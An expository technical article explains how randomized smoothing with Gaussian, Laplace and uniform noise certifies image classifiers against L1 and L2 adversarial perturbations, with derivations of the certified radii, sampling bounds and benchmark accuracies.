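# Laplace, uniform and other additive noise in randomized smoothing: certificates for L1 and general Lp attacks

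## How a vote over noisy inputs yields a guarantee

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably stable against small adversarial changes to its input. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, one can calculate a size below which no change to the input will alter the result. The calculation uses only the vote counts, so the method works for a neural network of any size or architecture. The noise may be Gaussian, Laplace, uniform or drawn from another distribution, and this choice determines which kinds of change the guarantee covers and how large they can be.

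An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker adds to an image x so that the classifier gets x + δ wrong, even though it looks just like x to a person. Many defences are empirical. In adversarial training, for instance, the developer generates such attacks during training and teaches the model to resist them. But failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists, and stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated size changes the prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that exact proof methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and that smoothing was the only certified defence that had scaled to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

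### Measuring a perturbation

The classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A 32 × 32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes, has d = 3,072. The usual measures of the size of a perturbation δ are the Lp norms, (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p). L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is Euclidean length, and L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest absolute change.

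Suppose an attacker changes the pixels of a four-pixel grey image by 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. This perturbation has an L1 norm of 0.9, an L2 norm of √(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.5, and an L∞ norm of 0.4.

An L1 limit restricts changes spread over many pixels more tightly than an L2 limit of the same size. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an attacker with an L2 budget of 1 can change one pixel by its whole range of 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. An L1 budget of 1 also allows one pixel to change by its whole range, but it allows only about 2.5 levels each over 100 pixels, and a quarter of a level each over 1,000. No perturbation has an L2 norm greater than its L1 norm, so any L2 guarantee of radius R is also an L1 guarantee of radius R, and noise designed for L1 attacks must certify a larger L1 radius to improve on it.

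### The vote and its margin

The ordinary model is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f gives most often under the noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is random noise.

The top-class probability, ρ, is the probability that f returns the winning label on a noisy copy of the input. It measures how decisively that label wins the vote, and certificates of this kind are derived from it.

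The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a 224 × 224 colour image, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per coordinate has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. The noise masks a small deliberate change, but a base classifier that has learned to handle noise can still recognise the image, because the noise has no pattern across the coordinates. A network trained only on clean images generally cannot, because noisy images look unlike anything in its training data, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with the same noise added. The guarantee holds however the base classifier was trained, but a poorly trained one yields a low ρ, and therefore a small radius or none.

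### Why a certificate must cover every classifier with the same ρ

When the attacker moves the input from x to x + v, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts by v. Let U be the region of input space where f returns a label other than the winner. Before the shift, a noisy copy falls in U with probability 1 − ρ. After the shift, this probability can be higher or lower, depending on where U lies.

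Nobody can work out the shape of U for a large network. Two networks may both have ρ = 0.9 at x, even if one has its competing region in the direction of the attack and the other has it in the opposite direction. A certificate computed from ρ alone is the same for both, so it has to hold for both, and for every other base classifier with that ρ. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, wrote this as a minimization: among all classifiers that return the label with probability ρ at x, find the lowest probability with which any of them returns it at x + v. The real base classifier is one of the candidates, so its probability of returning the label at x + v is at least this minimum.

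Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, stated the same problem from the competitors' side, and their form is the more convenient one here. Put the input at the origin and write q(U) for the probability that the noise lands in U. Their growth function is

G(p, v) = the supremum of q(U − v) over all regions U with q(U) = p.

Moving the region by −v has the same effect as moving the noise by v, so G(p, v) is the most that the probability of a region can become after the shift, given that it was p before. The prediction is safe against every perturbation of norm up to r if

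G(1 − ρ, v) stays below 1/2 for every v with ‖v‖ ≤ r.

The competing classes together then receive less than half the vote after the shift, so the original label receives more than half and still wins. The certified radius R is the shift size up to which this holds. A certificate is tight if no one could enlarge it using ρ alone, because some base classifier with that ρ fails just beyond R.

### Building the worst region

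The supremum can be found, even though U ranges over every region of a space with thousands of dimensions, because Neyman and Pearson solved an equivalent problem in 1933. They wanted the statistical test that most often detects an effect for a fixed rate of false alarms. If the unshifted noise is treated as "no effect" and the shifted noise as "effect", the region where the best test reports an effect is the worst region U.

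The solution is a greedy rule that adds points to U in decreasing order of the likelihood ratio q(z − v)/q(z) until U's probability before the shift reaches its limit of 1 − ρ. Here q(z) is the density at z before the shift, and q(z − v) is the density after it. No other region with the same probability before the shift has a higher probability after it. Any such region must replace some of the chosen points with others that have the same total probability before the shift. Those others have ratios that are no higher, so the exchange cannot increase the probability after the shift.

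As a simple example of the rule, suppose the noise lies on a line divided into cells of equal width. It falls in cells A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and is uniform within each cell. The attacker shifts this distribution one cell to the right.

| Cell | Probability before the shift | Probability after the shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
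| C | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | infinite |

Let ρ = 0.9, which leaves the competing classes an allowance of 0.1. Cell D uses none of this allowance, so the worst region includes all of it, which contributes 0.25 after the shift. The whole allowance then goes to part of cell C, where the shift doubles the probability, adding 0.2. The competing classes therefore get at most 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the prediction survives this shift whatever the base classifier is. With ρ = 0.85, the same steps give 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, and a certificate is impossible. The break-even value is ρ = 0.875. Certifying a whole radius requires the same check for every shift inside it, and the result then depends on the geometry of the noise.

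### The Gaussian certificate

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate the check takes a few lines. The likelihood ratio works out as

q(z − v)/q(z) = exp((2v·z − ‖v‖₂²)/(2σ²)),

and it depends on z only through v·z, that is, on how far z lies in the direction of the attack. Ranking points by the ratio therefore means ranking them by that distance. The worst region is a half-space: everything beyond a flat wall at right angles to v.

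Along any one direction, the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For the region behind the wall to have probability 1 − ρ, the wall must stand at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(ρ) from the input. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards the wall by ‖v‖₂, and the probability behind it becomes Φ(‖v‖₂/σ − Φ⁻¹(ρ)). This reaches 1/2 exactly when the centre reaches the wall. The certified radius is the distance to the wall:

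R = σ·Φ⁻¹(ρ).

With σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved this result and showed that it is tight. For any v longer than R, the half-space classifier has the observed ρ and changes its answer at x + v. So when only ρ is known, the perturbations that Gaussian smoothing provably resists form exactly an L2 ball of radius R. Two earlier proofs, one using differential privacy and one using information theory, gave smaller radii for the same noise.

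A certificate that is tight in this sense can still underestimate the robustness of a particular network. For a two-class linear classifier, the certificate equals the true distance to the decision boundary. But Cohen and colleagues also constructed a one-dimensional base classifier that returns the competing label only on an interval centred on the input. If the interval has Gaussian probability 0.46, then ρ = 0.54 and the certificate covers a radius of only 0.1σ. Moving the noise in either direction lowers the interval's probability, so no perturbation of any size actually changes the vote. A real network lies somewhere between these cases, and we can't tell where from ρ.

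Some of the slack comes from lumping all the competitors together. The full theorem uses two probabilities, p₁ for the winner and p₂ for the runner-up, and gives R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). A winner with 45% of the vote against a runner-up with 20% would get a radius of 0.36σ, where the rule based on ρ alone gives none. In practice nearly everyone sets p₂ = 1 − p₁, which brings back the simpler formula. Cohen and colleagues found that the votes the winner loses tend to go to a single runner-up, so this simplification usually shrinks the radius only a little. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) argues for the two-class radius, especially with heavy noise, which spreads the votes more evenly. It also acknowledges that valid confidence intervals for this radius need extra care because the estimated quantities depend on one another.

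Gaussian noise gives the same radius against L1 attacks as against L2 attacks, σ·Φ⁻¹(ρ), because the worst L1 attack of a given size changes only one coordinate, and the L1 and L2 norms of such a change are equal. The L1 radius is −λ·ln(2(1 − ρ)) for Laplace noise of scale λ and 2λ(ρ − 1/2) for uniform noise on a cube of half-side λ.

### Estimating ρ from samples

All these formulas require ρ, which is unknown for a neural network because computing it exactly would mean adding up the network's answers over a continuum of noisy images. (Some later, non-additive noise schemes have few enough outcomes to check them all.) The standard remedy is to sample in two steps. Yang and colleagues ran the base classifier on 64 noisy copies to choose the class, then on 100,000 to bound its probability. Cohen and colleagues used 100 and 100,000. The second step needs fresh copies because a class chosen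 for doing well in a sample tends to look better in that sample than it is. A wrong choice in the first step doesn't make the guarantee invalid, because the chosen class will normally fail to show a majority in the second step, and the procedure then abstains.

The bound is the Clopper–Pearson lower confidence limit, which comes from inverting the binomial distribution. If k of n copies vote for the chosen class and α is the permitted probability of failure, the limit is the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. The usual α is 0.001. The certificate uses this limit in place of ρ, and with probability at least 0.999 the prediction is constant within the resulting radius. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting the image fingerprints known as perceptual hashes, still follows this procedure step for step.

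For middling values of ρ the sampling costs little. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.989, and the Gaussian radius drops from 2.33σ to 2.29σ. Near certainty it costs a great deal. Suppose that all 100,000 copies agree. If the true probability is ρ, such a run has probability ρ^100000, so the most one can conclude with failure probability 0.001 is

ρ ≥ 0.001^(1/100000) ≈ 0.99993.

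That limits the certified Gaussian radius to about 3.8σ, even for a base classifier that returns the same label everywhere and so has an infinite true radius. More samples raise the limit only slightly. A million unanimous votes would raise it to about 4.35σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

Sampling on this scale is slow. On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies per image, it took 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy on ImageNet, with 12% abstentions. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that the Clopper–Pearson limit is conservative and proposes an optimal randomized interval instead. It also replaces the fixed number of samples with confidence sequences,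 which are bounds that remain valid as samples accumulate. *RRISE* (2026) lists other ways to reduce computation, such as using fewer samples for easy inputs. Its own method trains a surrogate model to estimate the radius.

The theorem applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system uses a finite sample of it. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to push the winner's share down to barely above one half. The ideal vote still has the same winner, but the system will often abstain because its sample is too small to distinguish 50.1% from 49.9%. The certificate rules out a confident wrong answer within the radius, but an attacker may still be able to make the system abstain.

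### Certified accuracy and the noise level

The usual score for a smoothed classifier is its certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and certifies to a radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. Reported figures are approximate because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction and found the difference negligible. For a score of 49% on 500 test images, their formula subtracts about one percentage point at 99.9% confidence.

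Their CIFAR-10 results with Gaussian noise, for L2 perturbations, show what the amount of noise does:

| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |
| Upper envelope | 83% | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

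More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. The sudden zeros appear because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25 that limit is about 0.95, so certified accuracy at r = 1.0 is zero however good the classifier is. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, from a classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy, and 12% at a radius of 3, from one with 44% ordinary accuracy.

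The last row is the upper envelope, the best certified accuracy at each radius over all the noise levels tried. Yang and colleagues compared noise distributions by their envelopes so that a poor choice of σ would not put any distribution at a disadvantage. No single model attains the envelope, so anyone deploying a smoothed classifier has to choose one σ and accept the accuracies in that row.

Comparing noises of different shape also requires a common measure of how much noise there is. The scale parameters will not do: with λ = 1, Laplace noise is nearly two and a half times as strong as uniform noise. Yang and colleagues defined the noise level σ for any distribution by

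σ² = E[‖ε‖₂²]/d,

so that σ is the root mean square noise per coordinate. For Gaussian noise it is the familiar standard deviation. They trained models at matching values of σ for every distribution, from 0.15 to 1.5, and went up to 3.5 for noises with cubical level sets, which needed the higher values to fill in the envelope at large radii.

Some papers instead condense the curve into one number, the average certified radius over the test set. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier can make this number arbitrarily large. For example, a model that labels every image "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10. Its votes on those images are unanimous, so each one gets the maximum radius of 3.8σ, and the average grows in proportion to σ. On a plot of certified accuracy, the same model is a flat line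 at 10%, which makes its poor accuracy obvious.

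## Laplace noise and the first L1 certificates

The first provable guarantee for smoothed classifiers came from research on data privacy, where Laplace noise was already a standard tool. Laplace noise adds an independent random number to each coordinate, with density exp(−|z|/λ)/(2λ). This curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, and its standard deviation is √2·λ. Because the coordinates are independent, their densities multiply, and the exponents add up to an L1 norm:

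q(z) = (2λ)^(−d) · exp(−‖z‖₁/λ).

Laplace noise has the same density at all points with the same L1 norm, so its level sets are cross-polytopes, which are diamonds in two dimensions and octahedra in three. This made it the natural first choice against L1 attacks.

### The differential-privacy argument

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one record in a database. A differentially private algorithm randomizes its output so that changing one record multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. A weaker version also allows a small additive error δ. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) pointed out that robustness to adversarial examples is a similar requirement. If we treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records, the output probabilities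 of a differentially private classifier change little when an attacker alters the pixels slightly.

For Laplace noise, the triangle inequality gives the size of the movement. Shifting the noise by v multiplies its density at a point z by

exp((‖z‖₁ − ‖z − v‖₁)/λ),

and the two norms in the exponent differ by at most ‖v‖₁. For an attack of L1 size r, the factor therefore lies between e^(−r/λ) and e^(r/λ) at every point. The probability of any region changes by a factor within the same limits, because it is a sum of densities over points. The noisy images that a network labels "cat" form such a region, however complicated the network is.

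Now apply this to the vote. The winner starts with a share ρ and keeps at least ρ·e^(−r/λ). The runner-up starts with at most 1 − ρ and rises to at most (1 − ρ)·e^(r/λ). The winner stays ahead as long as the first number exceeds the second, which holds for every r below

R = (λ/2)·ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Lecuyer and colleagues proved a more general condition that also covers Gaussian noise. The winner's average score must exceed e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^ε)·δ. Laplace noise is the case δ = 0 and ε = r/λ. The result holds for average scores as well as votes, because the average of an output between 0 and 1 is the integral, over thresholds from 0 to 1, of the probability that the output exceeds the threshold. They also allowed the noise to be added after an early layer of the network instead of at the input. The developer must then limit how much the preceding layers can magnify a perturbation,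 and scale the noise to match. They tested the system, PixelDP, on Google's Inception network for ImageNet. As far as they knew, no earlier certified defence had worked on a network and dataset of that size.

### Where the argument loses radius

The formula is quite conservative. For λ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, it gives a radius of ½·ln 9 ≈ 1.10. At that distance the factor e^(r/λ) is 3, so the winning class keeps at least 0.3 of the vote and its competitors together get at most 0.3. The certificate stops there because the two bounds meet. But the shares must add up to 1, so if the competitors have at most 0.3, the winning class has at least 0.7 and the prediction doesn't change.

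The argument assumes that the attack lowers the density by a factor of three throughout the winning class's region and raises it by a factor of three throughout the competitors' region. Either worst case might occur alone, but both cannot occur for the same base classifier.

Using the factor only once, on the competitors, removes the contradiction. They hold 1 − ρ before the shift and at most (1 − ρ)·e^(r/λ) after it, and the winner is safe while this stays below 1/2. Solving for r gives

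R = −λ·ln(2(1 − ρ)).

In the example the radius grows from 1.10 to 1.61, with the same noise and the same votes.

### The Rényi-divergence bound

The improved formula appears, in a slightly more general form, in work that measured the effect of an attack differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

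D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

The order α, which is greater than 1, controls how heavily the largest likelihood ratios count. The proof compares the divergence between the noise distributions before and after the attack with the smallest divergence between label probabilities that could make a different label the most likely. The first limits the divergence between the label probabilities, because applying a classifier cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. If the first is smaller than the second, the attack cannot change the predicted label.

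As α grows without limit, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, which for Laplace noise is r/λ. So in the limit the proof works with the same factor as the privacy argument, M = e^(r/λ). The minimum needed to change the label also has a simple derivation in this limit. Let p₁ and p₂ be the original shares of the winner and the runner-up. After the attack, no class has more than M times its original share. If the runner-up has caught up, the winner's new share is no larger than the runner-up's, so it is at most M·p₂ too. All the other classes together have at most M·(1 − p₁ − p₂). The new shares add up to 1, so

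1 ≤ M·(p₂ + p₂ + 1 − p₁ − p₂) = M·(1 − p₁ + p₂).

The label cannot change while M is smaller than 1/(1 − p₁ + p₂), which gives the radius −λ·ln(1 − p₁ + p₂). When p₁ = ρ and p₂ = 1 − ρ, the radius becomes −λ·ln(2(1 − ρ)).

For Gaussian noise, the same method certifies a smaller radius than the exact one. The Gaussian likelihood ratio is unbounded, so the proof must use a finite α. At ρ = 0.9, the best α gives a radius of about 1.03σ, while the exact radius is 1.28σ.

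With more than two classes, the privacy formula sometimes gives a larger radius than the Rényi formula. If the winner has 45% of the vote and the runner-up 20%, the privacy formula, (λ/2)·ln(p₁/p₂), gives 0.41λ, while the Rényi formula gives only 0.29λ. The requirement that the shares add up to 1 helps less here, because many of the votes the winner loses can go to classes other than the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) therefore states the Laplace certificate as the larger of the two radii, using the smallest λ if the coordinates have different scales. When p₂ = 1 − ρ, as in nearly all implementations, the Rényi formula always gives the larger radius.

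### The worst region under Laplace noise

These arguments prove that a radius of −λ·ln(2(1 − ρ)) is safe, but not that it is the largest radius that can be proved safe. Teng, Lee and Yuan (2019) showed that it is the largest in the two-class case. They found the worst region exactly, using the Neyman–Pearson rule that Cohen and colleagues had applied to Gaussian noise.

Suppose the attacker puts the whole budget r into the first coordinate. The other coordinates contribute equally to the density before and after the shift, so they cancel, and the likelihood ratio depends on z₁ alone:

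exp((|z₁| − |z₁ − r|)/λ).

This expression behaves differently in three zones.

| Position of z₁ | Likelihood ratio | Probability before the shift | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| r or more | e^(r/λ) | ½·e^(−r/λ) | ½ |
| between 0 and r | exp((2z₁ − r)/λ) | ½·(1 − e^(−r/λ)) | ½·(1 − e^(−r/λ)) |
| 0 or less | e^(−r/λ) | ½ | ½·e^(−r/λ) |

The ratio is constant on each of the two outer half-spaces and rises smoothly between them. It is therefore a mixed random variable, which takes its highest and lowest values with positive probability and is spread continuously over the range in between. Teng and coauthors had to handle this carefully because the Neyman–Pearson rule ranks points by their ratio, and all points in the same outer half-space are tied.

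The ties turn out to be harmless. The worst region U takes points from the top zone first, and since all of them have the same ratio, it makes no difference which ones it takes. Two cases remain:

- If the allowance 1 − ρ is no more than ½·e^(−r/λ), U fits entirely inside the top zone. Its probability grows by the full factor, to (1 − ρ)·e^(r/λ), which is at most 1/2.
- If the allowance is larger, U contains the whole top zone and part of the middle one. The top zone alone has probability 1/2 after the shift, because the shifted noise is centred on its edge. U therefore ends up with more than 1/2, and the competitors can win.

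The changeover comes at 1 − ρ = ½·e^(−r/λ), which is again

R = −λ·ln(2(1 − ρ)).

A simple base classifier fails just beyond this radius. It returns the winning label wherever z₁ is less than R and another label everywhere else. The noise lands beyond the boundary at z₁ = R with probability ½·e^(−R/λ) = 1 − ρ, so this classifier has exactly the observed ρ, and an attack that increases z₁ by slightly more than R changes its vote. As with Gaussian noise, the certified radius is the distance to a flat boundary, but the Laplace distribution's tail now determines that distance.

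With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the competitors' largest possible share is 0.27 at r = 1, reaches 0.5 at r = 1.61, and is 0.66 at r = 2. Past the certified radius it follows a different formula, 1 − e^(−r/λ)/(4(1 − ρ)), because U already contains the whole top zone and can grow only by adding points that gain less. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) derives both formulas, and hence the same radius, using optimization duality. *TSS* (2020), on certificates against image transformations, uses the Neyman–Pearson calculation for a single noisy variable to derive the version with separate p₁ and p₂.

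### Attacks spread over several coordinates

An attacker could also divide the budget among many pixels, and a certificate for the whole L1 ball has to cover this. By the triangle inequality, the likelihood ratio for any perturbation v with L1 norm r is at most e^(r/λ) everywhere, so the competitors' share is at most (1 − ρ)·e^(r/λ). For radii up to R, the attack on a single coordinate reaches this bound, so no other attack of the same size can do better.

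Dividing the budget usually does less damage. The density rises by the full factor e^(r/λ) only at points that lie beyond the shift in every attacked coordinate. If the attacker shifts k coordinates by v₁, …, v_k, with |v₁| + … + |v_k| = r, such points have probability

(½·e^(−|v₁|/λ)) × … × (½·e^(−|v_k|/λ)) = 2^(−k)·e^(−r/λ)

before the shift. Each additional coordinate halves it. In the example with ρ = 0.9 and r = 1.61, the single-coordinate attack has a top zone of probability 0.1, just enough for the competitors' whole allowance. If the attacker uses two coordinates, the zone shrinks to 0.05, and half of the allowance has to go to points where the density rises by less. The competitors then stay below 1/2.

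The certified L1 radius R therefore cannot be made larger, but most perturbations just outside the ball cannot change the vote either. For example, a perturbation spread thinly over thousands of pixels can have an L1 norm well above R and still be unable to change the vote of any base classifier with the same ρ. Under Gaussian noise, by contrast, every perturbation with an L2 norm above σ·Φ⁻¹(ρ) changes the vote of some base classifier with that ρ. Yang and colleagues later rederived the Laplace radius from the effect of very small shifts. This effect is linear in the shift, so its maximum over the L1 ball is at a corner, where only one coordinate changes.

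### How large the radii are

For λ = 1, the two certificates compare as follows.

| ρ | Privacy radius | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| 0.999 | 3.45 | 6.21 |

The radii nearly coincide when the vote is close. With ρ = ½ + t and t small, the privacy radius is (λ/2)·ln((1 + 2t)/(1 − 2t)) = λ·(2t + (8/3)t³ + …) and the tight one is −λ·ln(1 − 2t) = λ·(2t + 2t² + …), so both begin with 2λt. Near a tie, the winner and the competitors each hold about half the vote, and in the worst case the competitors gain what the winner loses, so counting both movements barely reduces the radius. As ρ approaches 1, the privacy radius grows like (λ/2)·ln(1/(1 − ρ)) and the tight radius like λ·ln(1/(1 − ρ)), so the ratio between them approaches two, and the better proof helps most on the inputs that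 a classifier recognises most confidently.

The tight formula still gives a larger radius when ρ is estimated from a finite sample. If the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the lower confidence limit on ρ is 0.99993, and the largest certifiable radius is 4.8λ with the privacy formula and 8.9λ with the tight one.

Gaussian noise also certifies a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(ρ) against L1 attacks, so it is the baseline for Laplace noise. Laplace noise with the same standard deviation has λ = σ/√2. At ρ = 0.9 it certifies 1.14σ, less than the Gaussian 1.28σ, but at ρ = 0.99 it certifies 2.77σ against 2.33σ. The two formulas cross at a ρ of about 0.95, so Laplace noise is better for inputs with a higher ρ, provided that the base classifier handles both kinds of noise equally well. Whether it does can't be determined from the formulas, since ρ itself depends on how the network responds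 to each noise.

### What the certificate achieved on images

Teng, Lee and Yuan used adversarial training for their base classifiers. Yang and colleagues replicated the method and found that ordinary training on images with added noise did just as well, so the simpler training was enough for later comparisons. Li and colleagues had trained their base classifiers with stability training, which earlier researchers had used to make classifiers more reliable on noisy images. It adds a penalty to the usual loss when the network's predictions for an image and a noisy copy differ, which directly raises ρ.

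The replication by Yang and colleagues gave these certified accuracies for Laplace noise against L1 attacks:

| L1 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 48% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 16% | 26% |
| 2.5 | 11% | 22% |
| 3.0 | 7% | 19% |
| 3.5 | 4% | 17% |
| 4.0 | 3% | 14% |

At a radius of 1, the certificate covered about two images in five on both benchmarks. At larger radii, accuracy fell much faster on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet images have far more pixels and remain recognisable under noise that makes a 32 × 32 image unrecognisable. These were the best certified L1 results on either benchmark until 2020, when uniform noise surpassed them at every radius in the table.

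## Uniform noise and the rule for independent coordinates

Uniform noise adds to each coordinate a random number drawn independently and evenly from the range −λ to λ. The noisy copies of an image fill a cube of side 2λ centred on the image, with density (2λ)^(−d) inside and zero outside. Lee and colleagues derived the L1 certificate for this noise as an introduction to their main subject, attacks that change a limited number of features, and ran no experiments with it. The proof only requires computing the volume of the overlap between two cubes.

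### Overlapping cubes

A perturbation δ moves the cube of noisy copies from x to x + δ. The old and new cubes divide the input space into four regions.

| Region | Density before the shift | Density after the shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cube only | (2λ)^(−d) | 0 | 0 |
| Both cubes | (2λ)^(−d) | (2λ)^(−d) | 1 |
| New cube only | 0 | (2λ)^(−d) | infinite |
| Neither cube | 0 | 0 | irrelevant |

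Let t be the share of the old cube that lies outside the new one. The cubes have the same size, so the same share of the new cube lies outside the old one. The greedy rule first gives the competing classes the whole region that only the new cube covers. This uses none of their allowance of 1 − ρ and brings them t after the shift. They then spend the allowance inside the overlap, where the shift changes nothing. Their share after the attack is therefore at most 1 − ρ + t, and the prediction is safe as long as

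t < ρ − 1/2.

The overlap is a box whose side along coordinate i has length 2λ − |δᵢ|, provided that no coordinate moves by more than 2λ. Dividing its volume by that of the cube gives

t = 1 − ∏(1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ)).

To express this through the L1 norm, multiply two of the factors: (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Repeating the step for one coordinate after another gives

t ≤ ‖δ‖₁/(2λ),

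with equality when only one coordinate changes. The worst attack of size r therefore puts the whole budget into a single coordinate and removes a share r/(2λ) of the cube. Setting this equal to ρ − 1/2 gives the certified radius:

R = 2λ(ρ − 1/2).

With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the radius is 0.8. An attack that changes one coordinate by 0.8 removes 40% of the cube, which is the limit. Changing two coordinates by 0.4 each removes only 1 − 0.8² = 36%.

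Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ₁ Certified Robustness*, proved a slightly more general version. Suppose that the base classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for a class, and let p(x) be the average of this score over the noise. The averages at x and at x + δ include the same contribution from the overlap. They can differ only through the two parts outside it, each of which has weight t, so they differ by at most t. It follows that

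|p(x + δ) − p(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

Such a function is 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in the L1 norm, meaning that a perturbation of L1 size r changes its value by at most r/(2λ). A vote is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1.

The Lipschitz property also gives a radius for several classes. If the winner starts with a share p₁ and the runner-up with p₂, the first falls and the second rises by at most r/(2λ), so the winner stays ahead up to

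R = λ(p₁ − p₂).

A winner with 45% of the vote against a runner-up with 20% gets a radius of 0.25λ. In the privacy argument for Laplace noise, counting both the winner's fall and the runner-up's rise made the radius smaller than necessary, because no single base classifier could produce both worst cases. With uniform noise, a single base classifier can produce both by assigning the region that the cube leaves to the winner and the region that it enters to the runner-up. With p₂ = 1 − ρ, the formula is again 2λ(ρ − 1/2).

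### Why the dimension drops out

The radius does not depend on the number of coordinates d. When the attack changes one coordinate, the cubes still coincide along all the others, and each of these contributes a factor of 1 to the overlap. The radius at a given λ and ρ is therefore the same for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates and an ImageNet image with about 150,000.

Spreading the budget thinly does nearly as much damage as concentrating it on one coordinate. If the attacker divides r equally among k coordinates, the lost share is 1 − (1 − r/(2λk))^k, which approaches 1 − e^(−r/(2λ)) as k grows. At ρ = 0.9, the concentrated attack reaches the limit at r = 0.80λ and the thinly spread one at r = 1.02λ. With a unanimous vote, these radii rise only to λ and 1.39λ. So the set of perturbations that uniform noise provably resists is only a little larger than the certified L1 ball. Laplace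 noise, by contrast, also resists thinly spread perturbations far outside its ball.

This makes uniform noise a poor defence against L∞ attacks, in which the attacker may change every coordinate by the same amount. Lee and colleagues derived the L∞ radius from the same overlap:

R∞ = 2λ(1 − (3/2 − ρ)^(1/d)).

For a CIFAR-10 image with ρ = 0.9 this is about 0.00033λ. With λ = 1, it is less than a tenth of one of the 255 brightness levels.

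### The ceiling at λ

The L1 radius cannot exceed λ, even when the vote is unanimous. A unanimous vote shows that the base classifier returns the label throughout the cube, but gives no information about its output elsewhere. A shift of λ along one coordinate moves half of the noisy copies out of the original cube, and the classifier may return another label for all of them. Lee and colleagues called the radius "inadequate" for this reason. Gaussian and Laplace noise impose no such maximum because their densities are positive everywhere, so a larger ρ always limits the competing classes further.

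In practice the number of samples limits the Gaussian and Laplace radii anyway, but it hardly affects the uniform one. With a permitted failure probability of 0.001, the largest certifiable radii are:

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit on ρ | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.986λ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.9999λ |

Taking a hundred times as many samples increases the Gaussian radius by more than half but the uniform radius by only about 1%. The uniform formula is linear in ρ, so underestimating ρ by 0.01 always lowers the radius by 0.02λ, even when ρ is near 1.

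### One rule for independent coordinates

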